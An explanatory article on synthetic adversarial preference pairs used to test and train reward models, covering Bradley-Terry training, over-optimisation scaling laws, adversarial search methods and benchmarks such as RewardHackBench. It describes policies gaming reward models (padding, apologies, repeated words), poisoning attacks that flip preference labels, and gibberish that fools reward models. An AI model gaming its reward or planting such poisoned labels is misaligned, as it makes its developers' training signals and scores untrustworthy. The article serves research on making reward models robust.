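# Synthetic adversarial preference pairs for testing and training reward models

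## Reward models, preference pairs and gaming

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, which should predict which responses people prefer. Developers of chat assistants rely on reward models because people cannot judge every response that a language model writes during training. Training adjusts the language model, known as the policy, to raise that score. If the reward model overrates some feature, such as length, the policy can raise its score by writing longer responses that are no better. Researchers call this gaming, or reward hacking.

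A synthetic adversarial preference pair is a machine-made example with one prompt and two responses, a better one (the "chosen" response) and a worse one (the "rejected" response). It is designed so that a reward model is likely to score the rejected response higher. Developers can test a reward model on such pairs or add them to the human-labelled pairs it learns from. They make these pairs because training on ordinary pairs leaves errors in the reward model that optimisation can exploit.

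### Learning a score from pairs

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the standard method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one in each pair. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find this much easier than writing an ideal answer. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

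To get from comparisons to scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that people prefer the chosen response depend only on the difference between the two scores, the margin:

$$P(\text{chosen preferred}) = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs:

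$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred is σ(2) = 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen response 1 point below, the margin is -1, the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. The slope of the loss determines how strongly each pair affects the model during training. Its magnitude is 0.12 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the misordered pair has about six times the effect. Adding 10 to every score changes none of these values because they depend only on the margin, so a score of 7 has no meaning on its own.

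A reward model can learn from any difference between the two responses in a preference pair. Liu and colleagues reproduce an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Two models responded to a prompt about who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer, which is correct and also much longer.

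Suppose a toy reward model gives *a* points for being correct and *b* points for being long. The margin on the PRISM pair is +2 and the loss is 0.13 whether *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.5 or *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1.5, so the pair can't be used to distinguish the two versions. A second pair can. The prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and one response is "Canberra" while the other confidently names Sydney and spends three paragraphs on its harbour and history. The first version scores the correct answer 1 point higher, and the second scores it 1 point lower, with a loss of 1.31. Real reward models have the same kind of ambiguity, although they use thousands of learned features instead of two, and none is labelled "length".

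### Optimising against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

Reinforcement learning does change it. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the policy's starting point:

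$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy and π_ref its starting version. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, and τ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/τ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this formula as an idealised stand-in for reinforcement learning.

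The formula shows how optimisation amplifies a small error. Suppose the starting policy gives the Sydney answer once in 200 attempts and "Canberra" otherwise, and the reward model scores Sydney 1 point higher. The optimised policy gives the Sydney answer 1.3% of the time with τ = 1, 22% with τ = 0.25 and 99% with τ = 0.1. Best-of-n sampling has the same effect because it selects the Sydney answer whenever at least one sample contains it. The probability of this is 2% with 4 samples and 72% with 256.

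### Why accuracy on held-out pairs does not prevent gaming

Developers commonly check a reward model by its accuracy on held-out human-labelled pairs. In the Australian example, about 1 in 100 pairs of random responses from the starting policy contains the Sydney answer. A reward model that misorders all of those pairs and gets the rest right scores about 99%, but using it for best-of-256 sampling gives users the wrong capital most of the time.

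Liu and colleagues argue that a reward model that predicts well on the distribution of responses annotators compared may not predict well on the distribution an optimised policy produces, and that optimisation concentrates on responses where the reward model's error is large. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to search for such responses and found that widely used reward models gave high scores to responses with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. Few human-labelled pairs would contain such responses, because ordinary policies seldom write them.

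Annotators are also biased, and collecting more human-labelled pairs of the same kind would not fix that. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets, and agreement with the user's beliefs is among the features that best predict human preference. Annotators can also make factual mistakes. One who does not know the capital of Australia may well mark the Sydney answer as better. If that pair is in the held-out set, a reward model that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

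Reward models also favour such features more than annotators do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated individual features and compared the models' preferences with those of people. The models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of evaluations. Length is not always a defect, though, since people sometimes ask for detail. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work on two corrections for length bias, both of which lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

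Small errors of this kind have spoiled real training runs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. The policy kept producing apologies, its rewards inflated, and the training run collapsed. ChatGPT had a milder problem, in which its answers increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and an optional "Nerdy" personality that accounted for 2.5% of responses produced 66.7% of them. OpenAI compared training outputs with and without the creature words and found that one reward signal gave higher scores to outputs with the words than to otherwise similar ones, according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*. OpenAI removed that signal and filtered the training data,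 as described in its post *Where the goblins came from*. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it showed a further rise.

### Over-optimisation and the simulated gold score

Measuring how gaming develops during optimisation requires many human judgments, because each stage needs a new batch. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by simulating the human judgments with a 6-billion-parameter "gold standard" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs, held out a tenth, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised against the proxies using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, with n up to 60,000.

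The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, then levelled off and fell. This is over-optimisation, and Gao and colleagues found that simple curves describe it. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes the accumulating damage that offsets it. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β - 1) for reinforcement learning, so a smaller β lets a developer optimise further before the gold score falls. Larger proxies had smaller β. The KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not change the gold score at any given distance from the start. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily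 on their training settings.

The Sydney answer illustrates their main explanation for the downturn. If longer answers are always better in the training pairs, the proxy learns that longer is better without limit, and optimisation lengthens the policy's answers past the point where that stops being true. They add that they had seen this happen in other experiments, with policies writing very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

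Gao and colleagues found weak evidence for their hypothesis that two proxies with equal loss on held-out pairs are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. So held-out performance does carry some information about robustness. But in the simulation the gold model labelled both the training and the held-out pairs, and its labels are correct by definition, so human biases play no part. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labels can differ from what people actually want, and that reward models resemble one another. The simulation would not reveal an error that the gold model shares with a proxy.

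More preference pairs improve a proxy, but very slowly. In the 2022 experiments, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and more data helped beyond that point. Aouad and colleagues later measured the gain using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score that a proxy could deliver grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to this quantity, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the gain by about 11%. The slow growth is more certain than the exact curve, since a plain logarithm fits almost equally well for the smallest proxy. The experiments involved neither human preferences nor actual policy training.

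The theory that Aouad and colleagues offer for this curve assumes that whoever selects the pairs knows nothing about the responses' rewards. Whoever makes an adversarial pair deliberately breaks this assumption by choosing responses because they are misjudged. The slow curve is therefore a reason to look for better pairs, not just more of them, though it doesn't prove that better pairs would avoid it. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptively selected pairs to future work.

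Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. They found that the same curve fits these methods as fits reinforcement learning, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of a gold score. Correcting for length did not reduce the problem and may have made it worse.

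Any repair also has a theoretical limit. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true score. Hacking in this sense is narrower than gaming, which also includes score gains that bring no improvement. They proved that, across all possible randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if either it or the true reward is constant, and a constant reward is useless. Adding pairs can therefore at best delay gaming or make it rarer.

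### The 2016 proposal

The idea of searching for a reward function's mistakes before the policy finds them goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). Its running example is a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. Amodei and colleagues observed that the learning system may be powerful, while the reward function is fixed and cannot respond to attempts to game it. Under the heading "Adversarial Reward Functions", they suggested making the reward function an agent that looks for situations that the system rates as high in reward but a human labels as low. In the Australian example, this agent would search for the Sydney answer and show it to a person who knows the capital. They added that the checking agent has to be more powerful, in some subtle sense, than the agent it checks.

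Two years later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, listed reward models' vulnerability to adversarial inputs as one possible source of gaming. They thought an agent might have some trouble exploiting this vulnerability, because it would first have to bring about the right observations in its environment. That obstacle mostly disappears for a language model, because the reward model takes the policy's text directly as input.

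Bukharin and colleagues note that the 2016 paper did not implement its proposal, and that having people label everything such a search finds would be expensive and difficult. Their method replaces the human labeller with a second reward model, and looks for responses that the reward model under attack scores highly but the second model scores low. This makes the search affordable, but a disagreement between two reward models is weaker evidence than a human judgment, and the second model may be the one that is wrong.

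## When a synthetic pair counts as adversarial

Take a prompt x and two responses, A and B. The pair is adversarial for a particular reward model, the target, if the reference judgment ranks A above B while the target scores B above A. The reference judgment is whatever the developer treats as correct, such as a person's verdict or a stronger model's. Writing g for the reference score and r for the target's score, the two conditions are

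$$g(x,A) > g(x,B) \quad \text{and} \quad r(x,B) > r(x,A)$$

A developer can design a pair to meet both conditions, but the target may still order it correctly. A pair that the target orders incorrectly is called a fooled pair. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a flawed one. They ran eight reward models on its legal and compliance questions and identified the three or four kinds of flaw that each model handled worst. Even on those flaws, an average of only 9.1 pairs out of 19.6 fooled the model.

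### Ruling out reversals by chance

Adv-RM, Bukharin and colleagues' method for training a language model to find such responses, uses these two conditions as its standard criterion for a successful attack. But similar responses can meet them by chance. If two versions of an answer differ by one synonym, g and r each give them nearly equal scores, and which version scores higher is nearly random. The two models will often rank such a pair differently even when neither has a flaw worth repairing.

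Their strict criterion therefore asks for a large error. It uses z-scores, which count how many standard deviations a score lies from the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt:

$$z_r(x,B) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad z_g(x,B) < -1.96$$

The target reward model has to score B above the average ordinary response, while the gold reward model has to score B far below that average. Bukharin and colleagues describe a standardized score of -1.96 as the cutoff for the bottom 5% of ordinary responses. If scores are normally distributed, it is the cutoff for the bottom 2.5%, because the 5% figure counts both tails.

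The choice of criterion changes the results a lot. An older attack that swaps words for synonyms met the standard criterion on 18.8% of test prompts and the strict one on none. A policy that Bukharin and colleagues deliberately over-optimised met the standard criterion on 7.6% and the strict one on 1.3%, and many of its responses were good but had quirks such as too much formatting. Adv-RM's attacks met both criteria on every test prompt.

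The strict criterion describes a single response, not a pair, so a response can meet it even when the target orders the pair correctly. Suppose response B meets the criterion with a z-score of +0.2 from the target and -2.5 from the gold model. If A is an ordinary response with a z-score of +1 from the target and 0 from the gold model, the target still correctly prefers A. A developer who wants a pair that the target misorders therefore still has to compare the target's scores for both responses. The strict criterion also needs a numerical gold score, and Bukharin and colleagues use only the standard criterion when people or language models judge the responses.

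### Good responses with scores that are too low

Adv-RM looks for bad responses with high scores. REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), also looks for good responses with low scores. It uses the reward model's own scores to steer a language model towards responses that the reward model misjudges. A response counts as a failure if it clearly belongs to the preferred or non-preferred class but its score fits the other class.

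Formally, they start from a human-labelled pair with a preferred response y₊ and a non-preferred response y₋. They generate variants y′₊ and y′₋ that should keep the class of the originals, and count a failure when either of these holds:

$$r(x,y'_+) < r(x,y_-) \quad \text{or} \quad r(x,y_+) < r(x,y'_-)$$

The left-hand inequality catches a good variant that scores below the original bad response, and the right-hand one catches a bad variant that scores above the original good response. Each failure is also a reversed pair, so the formulation is compatible with the two conditions above. It also shows which response the model misjudged, which a reversed pair alone can't show because only the difference between two scores has meaning. Errors that score good responses too low also matter for training, since the policy learns to avoid those responses.

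The weak point is the clear class. In one of Pathmanathan and Huang's examples, somebody asks what to put in a shampoo bottle as a prank. The preferred response suggests glitter and scores 3.2. The non-preferred one suggests cat litter and crushed vitamins, which might cause an allergic reaction, and scores 0.7. The generated "preferred" variant is a rambling refusal full of misspellings and scores -3.6. It is harmless, which is what they measured when they checked classes, but I doubt that most people would call it the better answer, so the low score may not be much of a mistake. In another example, about a cyberattack, both original responses explain how to carry one out. The label records which of the two harmful answers an annotator disliked less, so a variant that inherits the label "preferred" need not be a good response.

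### Pairs that look similar

Several other kinds of preference pair resemble adversarial ones. The table returns to the question about Australia's capital.

| Kind of pair | Example | Label and score |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | "Canberra" is chosen over the Sydney answer | The label is right, and the target scores Sydney higher |
| Difficult | "Canberra, founded in 1913" is chosen over "Canberra, founded in 1931" | The label is right, and the target may agree with it |
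| Mislabelled | An annotator believes the Sydney answer and marks it as chosen | The label is wrong by accident |
| Poisoned | An attacker marks the Sydney answer as chosen | The label is wrong on purpose |
| Invariance | "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" | Neither is better, and the scores should match |
| Ordinary synthetic | A model scores 64 answers and keeps the highest and lowest | The label comes from the scoring model, which agrees with it |

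Researchers often call a pair difficult when its two responses have similar scores. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) uses this definition and reports that policies trained on 5,000 small-gap pairs did worse than those trained on 5,000 large-gap pairs. It argues that small-gap pairs, which other work commonly discards, are still informative with suitable training. But an adversarial pair can have a very large gap, with the worse response scoring far higher. A developer who searches only for small gaps will miss the responses that the target reward model overrates most.

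*Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025), which used a 70-billion-parameter language model as the annotator, found more labelling errors on harder pairs. If the target orders a mislabelled pair correctly, it contradicts the label, just as it does when a correctly labelled pair fools it. Suppose annotators mislabel 10% of pairs and the target misorders 5%, independently. Among 1,000 pairs, the target contradicts the label on 140. The label is wrong in 95 of these, and the target is wrong in the other 45. If every disagreement were counted as adversarial, about two thirds of the resulting dataset would have false labels. The assumed 10% is within the range of error rates that *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates for public preference datasets, which runs from minor to nearly 50%.

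*RE-PO* (2025) gives a real example in which the prompt asks for a single integer between 1 and 14 and nothing else. The "chosen" response gives the correct number, 13, then adds a long series of further problems and solutions, many of them wrong. A reward model that penalised this response for ignoring the instruction would count as fooled, because the pair labels the response as the better one.

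Poisoning also produces false labels, but the attacker aims to corrupt a reward model or policy during training, not to expose an existing error in a reward model. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack that reverses the labels on pairs about a chosen topic. A few reversals may be enough. In *SAFER* (2025), flipping between 0.5% and 5% of labels damaged a reward model's safety judgments, while its chat judgments stayed comparable to the original model's at some of those rates. Attackers can also add new pairs to a clean dataset, as in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025). This looks the same from the outside as adding adversarial pairs, but differs in whether the labels are true.

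Neither response in an invariance pair is better, but a reward model's failure on one can be used to build an adversarial pair. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points to any response that ends with a sentence calling itself helpful and safe. Scoring the same response with and without that sentence reveals the error. If the sentence is then added to a worse response that originally scored 1.5 points below a better one, the order reverses. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) runs this kind of test on pairs that a reward model initially ordered correctly, adding endorsements to the worse response or warnings to the better one. It also includes a deliberately poisoned reward model, and in one test of that model, 92.5% of the correct preferences reversed.

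Most synthetic preference data serves a different purpose, getting more pairs without paying for more annotation. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson et al., 2024) samples up to 64 responses to a prompt, has a base preference model pick the best and the worst, and trains a reward model on the resulting pairs. This raised accuracy on held-out human preferences by up to about 2.3%. But the base model always agrees with the labels it assigned, so none of these pairs can fool it, though they could fool another model.

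Pace and colleagues prove that if the base model's preference probabilities are never wrong by more than ε, then with enough samples the label is correct with probability at least 1 - 2ε. The assumption has to hold for every pair of responses, but adversarial responses are the ones for which a model is badly wrong. If a base model overrates the Sydney answer, and the policy gives it once in 200 attempts, then 27% of 64-sample batches contain it. It may become the chosen response in any of those batches, and if it does, the new reward model learns the base model's mistake.

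### One model's flaw or a common one

Because the definition specifies a target reward model, a pair can be adversarial for one model and trivial for another. Bukharin and colleagues found that missing punctuation fooled one reward model, random text fooled another, and a third, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, overrated responses that repeat the prompt. Attacks transferred weakly for the Skywork model and not at all between the other two.

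Flaws that a person would think of in advance tend to be more widespread among reward models. RewardHackBench includes legal answers from which GPT-5-mini had removed hedges such as "likely" and "generally". Liu, Bo and colleagues gave the same 20 training pairs of this kind to all eight of their reward models. The number of pairs that fooled a model ranged from 6, for two of the models, to all 20, for another. Invented court cases affected the models less evenly. On the test pairs, the smallest model preferred the honest answer only 34% of the time, and the largest 98% of the time.

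Shared training data is one cause of shared flaws. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) trained several reward models on preference data biased towards responses that mention "AI". They all learned the bias, scoring the biased response higher in 63% to 97% of pairs, compared with 13% to 30% for four outside reward models.

A shared base model probably contributes as well, though the evidence comes from transferring corrections between models rather than pairs. *SteerRM* (2026) located internal features for Markdown formatting in one reward model, and suppressing the same features improved accuracy on hard pairs in five others from the same Llama family. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to reweight training pairs. Retraining a smaller Gemma model with the new weights raised its accuracy on hard pairs by up to 16 points, but a Llama model gained at most 2.8 points.

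### Where the label comes from

The condition on the target is easy to check because it takes only two scores. The reference judgment is harder to get, and developers have several ways to get one.

A developer can construct a pair by adding a flaw to a good response. The edit then determines the label, provided that the original was good and the edit made it worse. In one category, RewardHackBench restates the good answer in heavier legal language, keeps the conclusion, and labels the result as worse. That is close to an invariance pair, and a lawyer might not mind the change. An edit may also change more than intended. In the benchmark's sample pair, a tenant asks about defences against eviction and what procedural steps to take. The flawed response cites an invented or unsupported case, but it also omits several steps that the good response lists, such as replying to the court in time and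 attending hearings. The label is still right, but a reward model could order this pair correctly because of the missing steps, even if it couldn't detect a fake citation.

**Human review.** Liu, Bo and colleagues had three law students, supervised by attorneys, check their legal pairs and reject or revise any pair in which the good response was wrong or the flawed one had unrelated errors. This should catch many bad edits. However, the reviewers were shown which response was supposed to lose and why, which makes it easier to agree with the label than to notice that it's wrong. The four annotators in the Adv-RM experiments did not know which attack had produced a response, and they could rate two responses as similar in quality. They rated only 50 samples per method, and expert time limits how many pairs can be reviewed this way.

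For some tasks, a program can check the answer. Bukharin and colleagues point out that this restricts the method to tasks with rules, such as school mathematics. A program also checks only what its programmer specified, so one that searches for "Canberra" would accept the wrong answer "Sydney, not Canberra".

A stronger language model can act as a judge and compare responses to almost any prompt, but judges can disagree. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia, human annotators confirmed 83% of the attacks, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71% and a 405-billion-parameter Llama model confirmed 24%. The researchers showed each model judge the two responses in both orders and counted only consistent answers, so position bias doesn't explain the gap. They suggest that the adversarial responses may fool the judges too. A developer who relied on the Llama judge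 alone would have concluded that this reward model was fairly robust.

**Disagreement between reward models.** Adv-RM uses a low score from a second reward model in place of a human label, which works well only for extreme cases. In a simulated setting with a known gold score, the correlation between disagreement and gold score was -0.70 for Adv-RM's responses and -0.05 for ordinary ones. The method also misses any flaw that both models share, and the results on shared training data suggest that such flaws will be common if a developer trains both models on the same pairs.

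Sometimes it is obvious which response in a pair is better. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found text that any reader would recognise as meaningless, yet a leading reward model scored it far above reference answers from GPT-5. The same model correctly gave random tokens very low scores, so strange text is not adversarial by itself.

### Four cases

**A response that repeats the prompt** is adversarial for the Skywork model above, which can score such responses highly. A response that only restates the question is worse than almost any attempt at an answer, and the annotators confirmed every attack on this model that they rated. But the label depends on the prompt, because repeating a sentence is correct when the user asks for it.

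**A correct answer without a needed caveat.** RewardHackBench creates such pairs by removing hedges, and across the eight models the better response scored higher between 21% and 77% of the time. The responses in these pairs have almost the same length, so a preference for long answers doesn't explain the errors. Removing "likely" makes an answer wrong if the law really is uncertain, but it improves "the capital of Australia is likely Canberra". Somebody who knows the subject has to decide whether the caveat is needed, because a rule that deletes hedges automatically will produce some pairs with the labels reversed.

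**A long answer that some readers prefer.** The reference judgment depends on which readers are asked. Suppose 60% prefer the long answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the correct margin is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points in favour of the long answer. A reward model with a margin of 3 points predicts that 95% of readers prefer it. This model badly overrates length, but the pair is not adversarial because the model's order matches the majority's. The definition therefore excludes exaggerated preferences that point in the right direction.

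If only 45% prefer the long answer and the target slightly favours it, the pair meets the standard criterion but is weak evidence of a flaw. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) simulated such cases by giving a share of its training pairs a preference probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and the learned rewards led to worse choices as that share grew. One way to avoid such pairs is to require a real defect. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) asks a language model to list only flaws that definitely make a response worse for its reader, ignore neutral style choices, and return an empty list if it finds no flaws. Length alone would not count as a flaw under that rule, but three paragraphs of padding might.

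**Two answers of equal quality.** This pair can't be adversarial because neither answer should win. Choosing a winner anyway would teach the reward model to value whatever happens to differ between them. A tie can still be useful with a label of 0.5, which *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) assigns to near-equal examples when it simulates human feedback on an agent's behaviour. With margin m, the usual loss becomes

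$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-m)$$

The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.55 at a margin of 3 in either direction. It therefore penalises any preference between the two answers, so an invariance pair can serve as training data.

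## Writing a chosen flaw into a good response

The most direct way to make a synthetic adversarial pair is to damage a good response. A developer picks a flaw, such as an invented citation, and has a language model add it to the response without changing anything else. If a reward model scores the flawed version higher, the flaw is probably the reason, because the two responses should differ in only that way.

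### Building RewardHackBench

RewardHackBench contains 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance made this way. Liu, Bo and colleagues defined eight flaws for the pairs. Two attorneys admitted to the New York Bar drafted or revised the questions and the good responses, starting from examples written by a language model and from existing legal benchmarks. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good response to contain one of the flaws, with instructions to keep the original length and structure.

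Without the instruction about length, a reward model that favours longer responses could fail the test even if it is sensitive to the flaw. The flawed responses have 1.01 times as many words as the good ones on average. But reward models read tokens, which are often fragments of words, and a short case citation such as "247 A.3d 711" probably takes many tokens. In the category where GPT-5-mini added citations that don't support the argument, the average word-count ratio is 1.001. Yet in the 19 of these pairs set aside for training, the flawed responses were 41 tokens longer on average, counted with one reward model's tokenizer, and no pair matched to within five tokens. A preference for length could therefore still explain some errors on these pairs. The pairs with removed caveats match much better, with 17 out of 20 within five tokens.

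The law students who reviewed the pairs also had to check that the flaw wasn't too obvious. A rewrite with broken grammar or missing formatting would be easy to reject for reasons unrelated to the intended flaw. When a pair needed changes, the students made the smallest edit that would fix it and then checked it again.

The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, a 2023 benchmark by Zeng and colleagues that tests whether a model can tell which of two responses follows an instruction. In 226 of them, the rejected response is a fluent answer to a different question. In another 47 it is a confident but wrong response from a GPT model, in 46 it is a distractor designed by hand, and in 100 it has flaws that occurred naturally. None were made by planting a flaw in the good response, so they are a different kind of test from the legal pairs.

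### How eight reward models scored

Liu, Bo and colleagues used 70% of the legal pairs and all of the LLMBar pairs for testing, 967 in total. They measured the gold-preference rate, which is the share of pairs where the reward model scores the better response higher. Ties count as failures. The eight models, with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters, had average rates from 67.53% to 84.07%, compared with 50% for guessing.

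The results for the legal flaws vary a lot more than these averages:

| Flaw | What the rewrite does | Lowest model | Mean of eight | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented sources | Cites cases that don't exist | 34% | 77% | 98% |
| Legal padding | Restates the answer in heavier legal language | 61% | 78% | 87% |
| Useless citations | Adds citations that don't support the argument | 46% | 71% | 96% |
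| Missing element | Leaves out one part of a legal test | 46% | 62% | 79% |
| Reversed burden | Puts the burden of proof on the wrong party | 87% | 97% | 100% |
| Slanted reasoning | Bends the reasoning towards what the user wants | 51% | 84% | 99% |
| Disclaimers | Replaces the answer with legal disclaimers | 64% | 87% | 99% |
| Removed caveats | Deletes words such as "likely" and "generally" | 21% | 60% | 77% |

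Six of the eight models made no mistakes on the reversed burden of proof, but none scored above 79% when an element was missing. One plausible reason is that a reversed burden leaves a false statement in the text, while detecting a missing element requires knowledge of what should have been there.

GRM-Llama-3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, has the lowest score in the table, 21.43% on removed caveats. It preferred the better response in 15 of 70 pairs. A model that could not detect the flaw would score near 50%, so this one favours the more confident wording.

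With so few pairs per flaw, many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. If a model gets 71% of 70 pairs right, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.71 \times 0.29}{70}} \approx 0.106$$

or about 11 percentage points either way. Four models scored between 71% and 77% on removed caveats, and these results don't show which of them is best. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM scored 40% on the same flaw, which Liu, Bo and colleagues call a severe failure, but its margin runs from about 29% to 51% and so just includes guessing. GRM's 21% is a much safer result. Its margin runs from 12% to 31%, and this is the same model that all 20 of the training pairs fooled.

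The margin of error covers only chance differences in which pairs ended up in the test, not the choice of rewriter. GPT-5-mini planted all the legal flaws, and another rewriter might have made them more or less subtle.

The overall averages are more precise, to within about 3 points, but they depend on the mix of pairs. The largest model, InternLM2-reward with 20 billion parameters, averaged 79.94%, behind Skywork models with 3 billion and 8 billion. Against each of them, it did better on six of the 13 kinds of flaw and worse on five, although Liu, Bo and colleagues write that it did worse than both on most kinds. On the legal pairs, it got 453 of 548 right, compared with 452 for the 3-billion model and 441 for the 8-billion one. Its lower average comes from LLMBar, where it got 320 of 419 right and the 8-billion model got 372.

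### Planting an attractive feature

RewardHackBench starts from a flaw. Researchers can also start from a feature that a reward model might score too highly, such as length or technical vocabulary. Adding such a feature doesn't always make a response worse, so the edit doesn't determine which response should be labeled better.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* deals with this by asking people. It covers five features: length, lists, jargon, flattering agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote 100 answers to exaggerate it. The model then rewrote the exaggerated answers to undo the change, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. They did not compare against the original answer because any rewrite also changes small details of wording, which would have been mixed up with the effect of the feature. RewardHackBench has no second rewrite, so its flawed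 responses may contain traces of GPT-5-mini's editing.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which response was better. Four reward models trained on the same preference data disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, but on only about 15% for lists. The models chose the list 89.5% of the time, which would have looked like a serious bias without the human votes. But if both figures for lists describe the same models, people must have preferred the list in at least 74% of the pairs.

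The reward models' preference for these features may come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one of the responses had a list, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. But on the test pairs, the five features correlated positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36 on average) and negatively with people's choices (-0.12 on average).

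The researchers then fine-tuned the models on extra pairs with the exaggerated response marked as worse. The disagreement rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated response fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. The models maintained their performance on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The improvement is modest, and the labels are questionable for lists, because marking every list as worse would contradict the human majority on most of the pairs that people judged.

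PreferenceHack, a benchmark in *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025), relies on construction alone to decide which response is better. It has six parts, each with 80 example pairs and 920 test pairs. GPT-4o-mini wrote the biased responses. The last column shows how often GPT-4o, acting as a judge, picked the response labelled as better:

| Part | Response labelled better | Response labelled worse | GPT-4o |
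|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A person's short summary of a Reddit post | A wordy, repetitive summary of the same post | 4% |
| Format | The reply that annotators preferred | The other reply, rewritten as an unhelpful list | 48% |
| Positivity | A normal answer | The same answer made upbeat and stripped of useful information | 92% |
| Image and length | A correct caption | A wrong caption, made wordy | 22% |
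| Image and format | A correct caption | A wrong caption, turned into a list | 56% |
| Image and positivity | A correct caption | A wrong caption, made upbeat | 88% |

GPT-4o chose the short summary in only 36 of 920 pairs, which may reflect problems with the labels as well as an extreme length bias. The main text of the paper describes the biased responses as longer versions of incorrect ones, but the instructions to GPT-4o-mini asked for about five repetitive sentences with no new facts and did not ask for a mistake. Some of the wordy summaries may well be better than what a Reddit user wrote, and there are no human votes to check this against. The image captions are a better test because a wrong caption is still wrong when it is longer. GPT-4o got only 22% of those right, so a good part of the length bias seems to be real.

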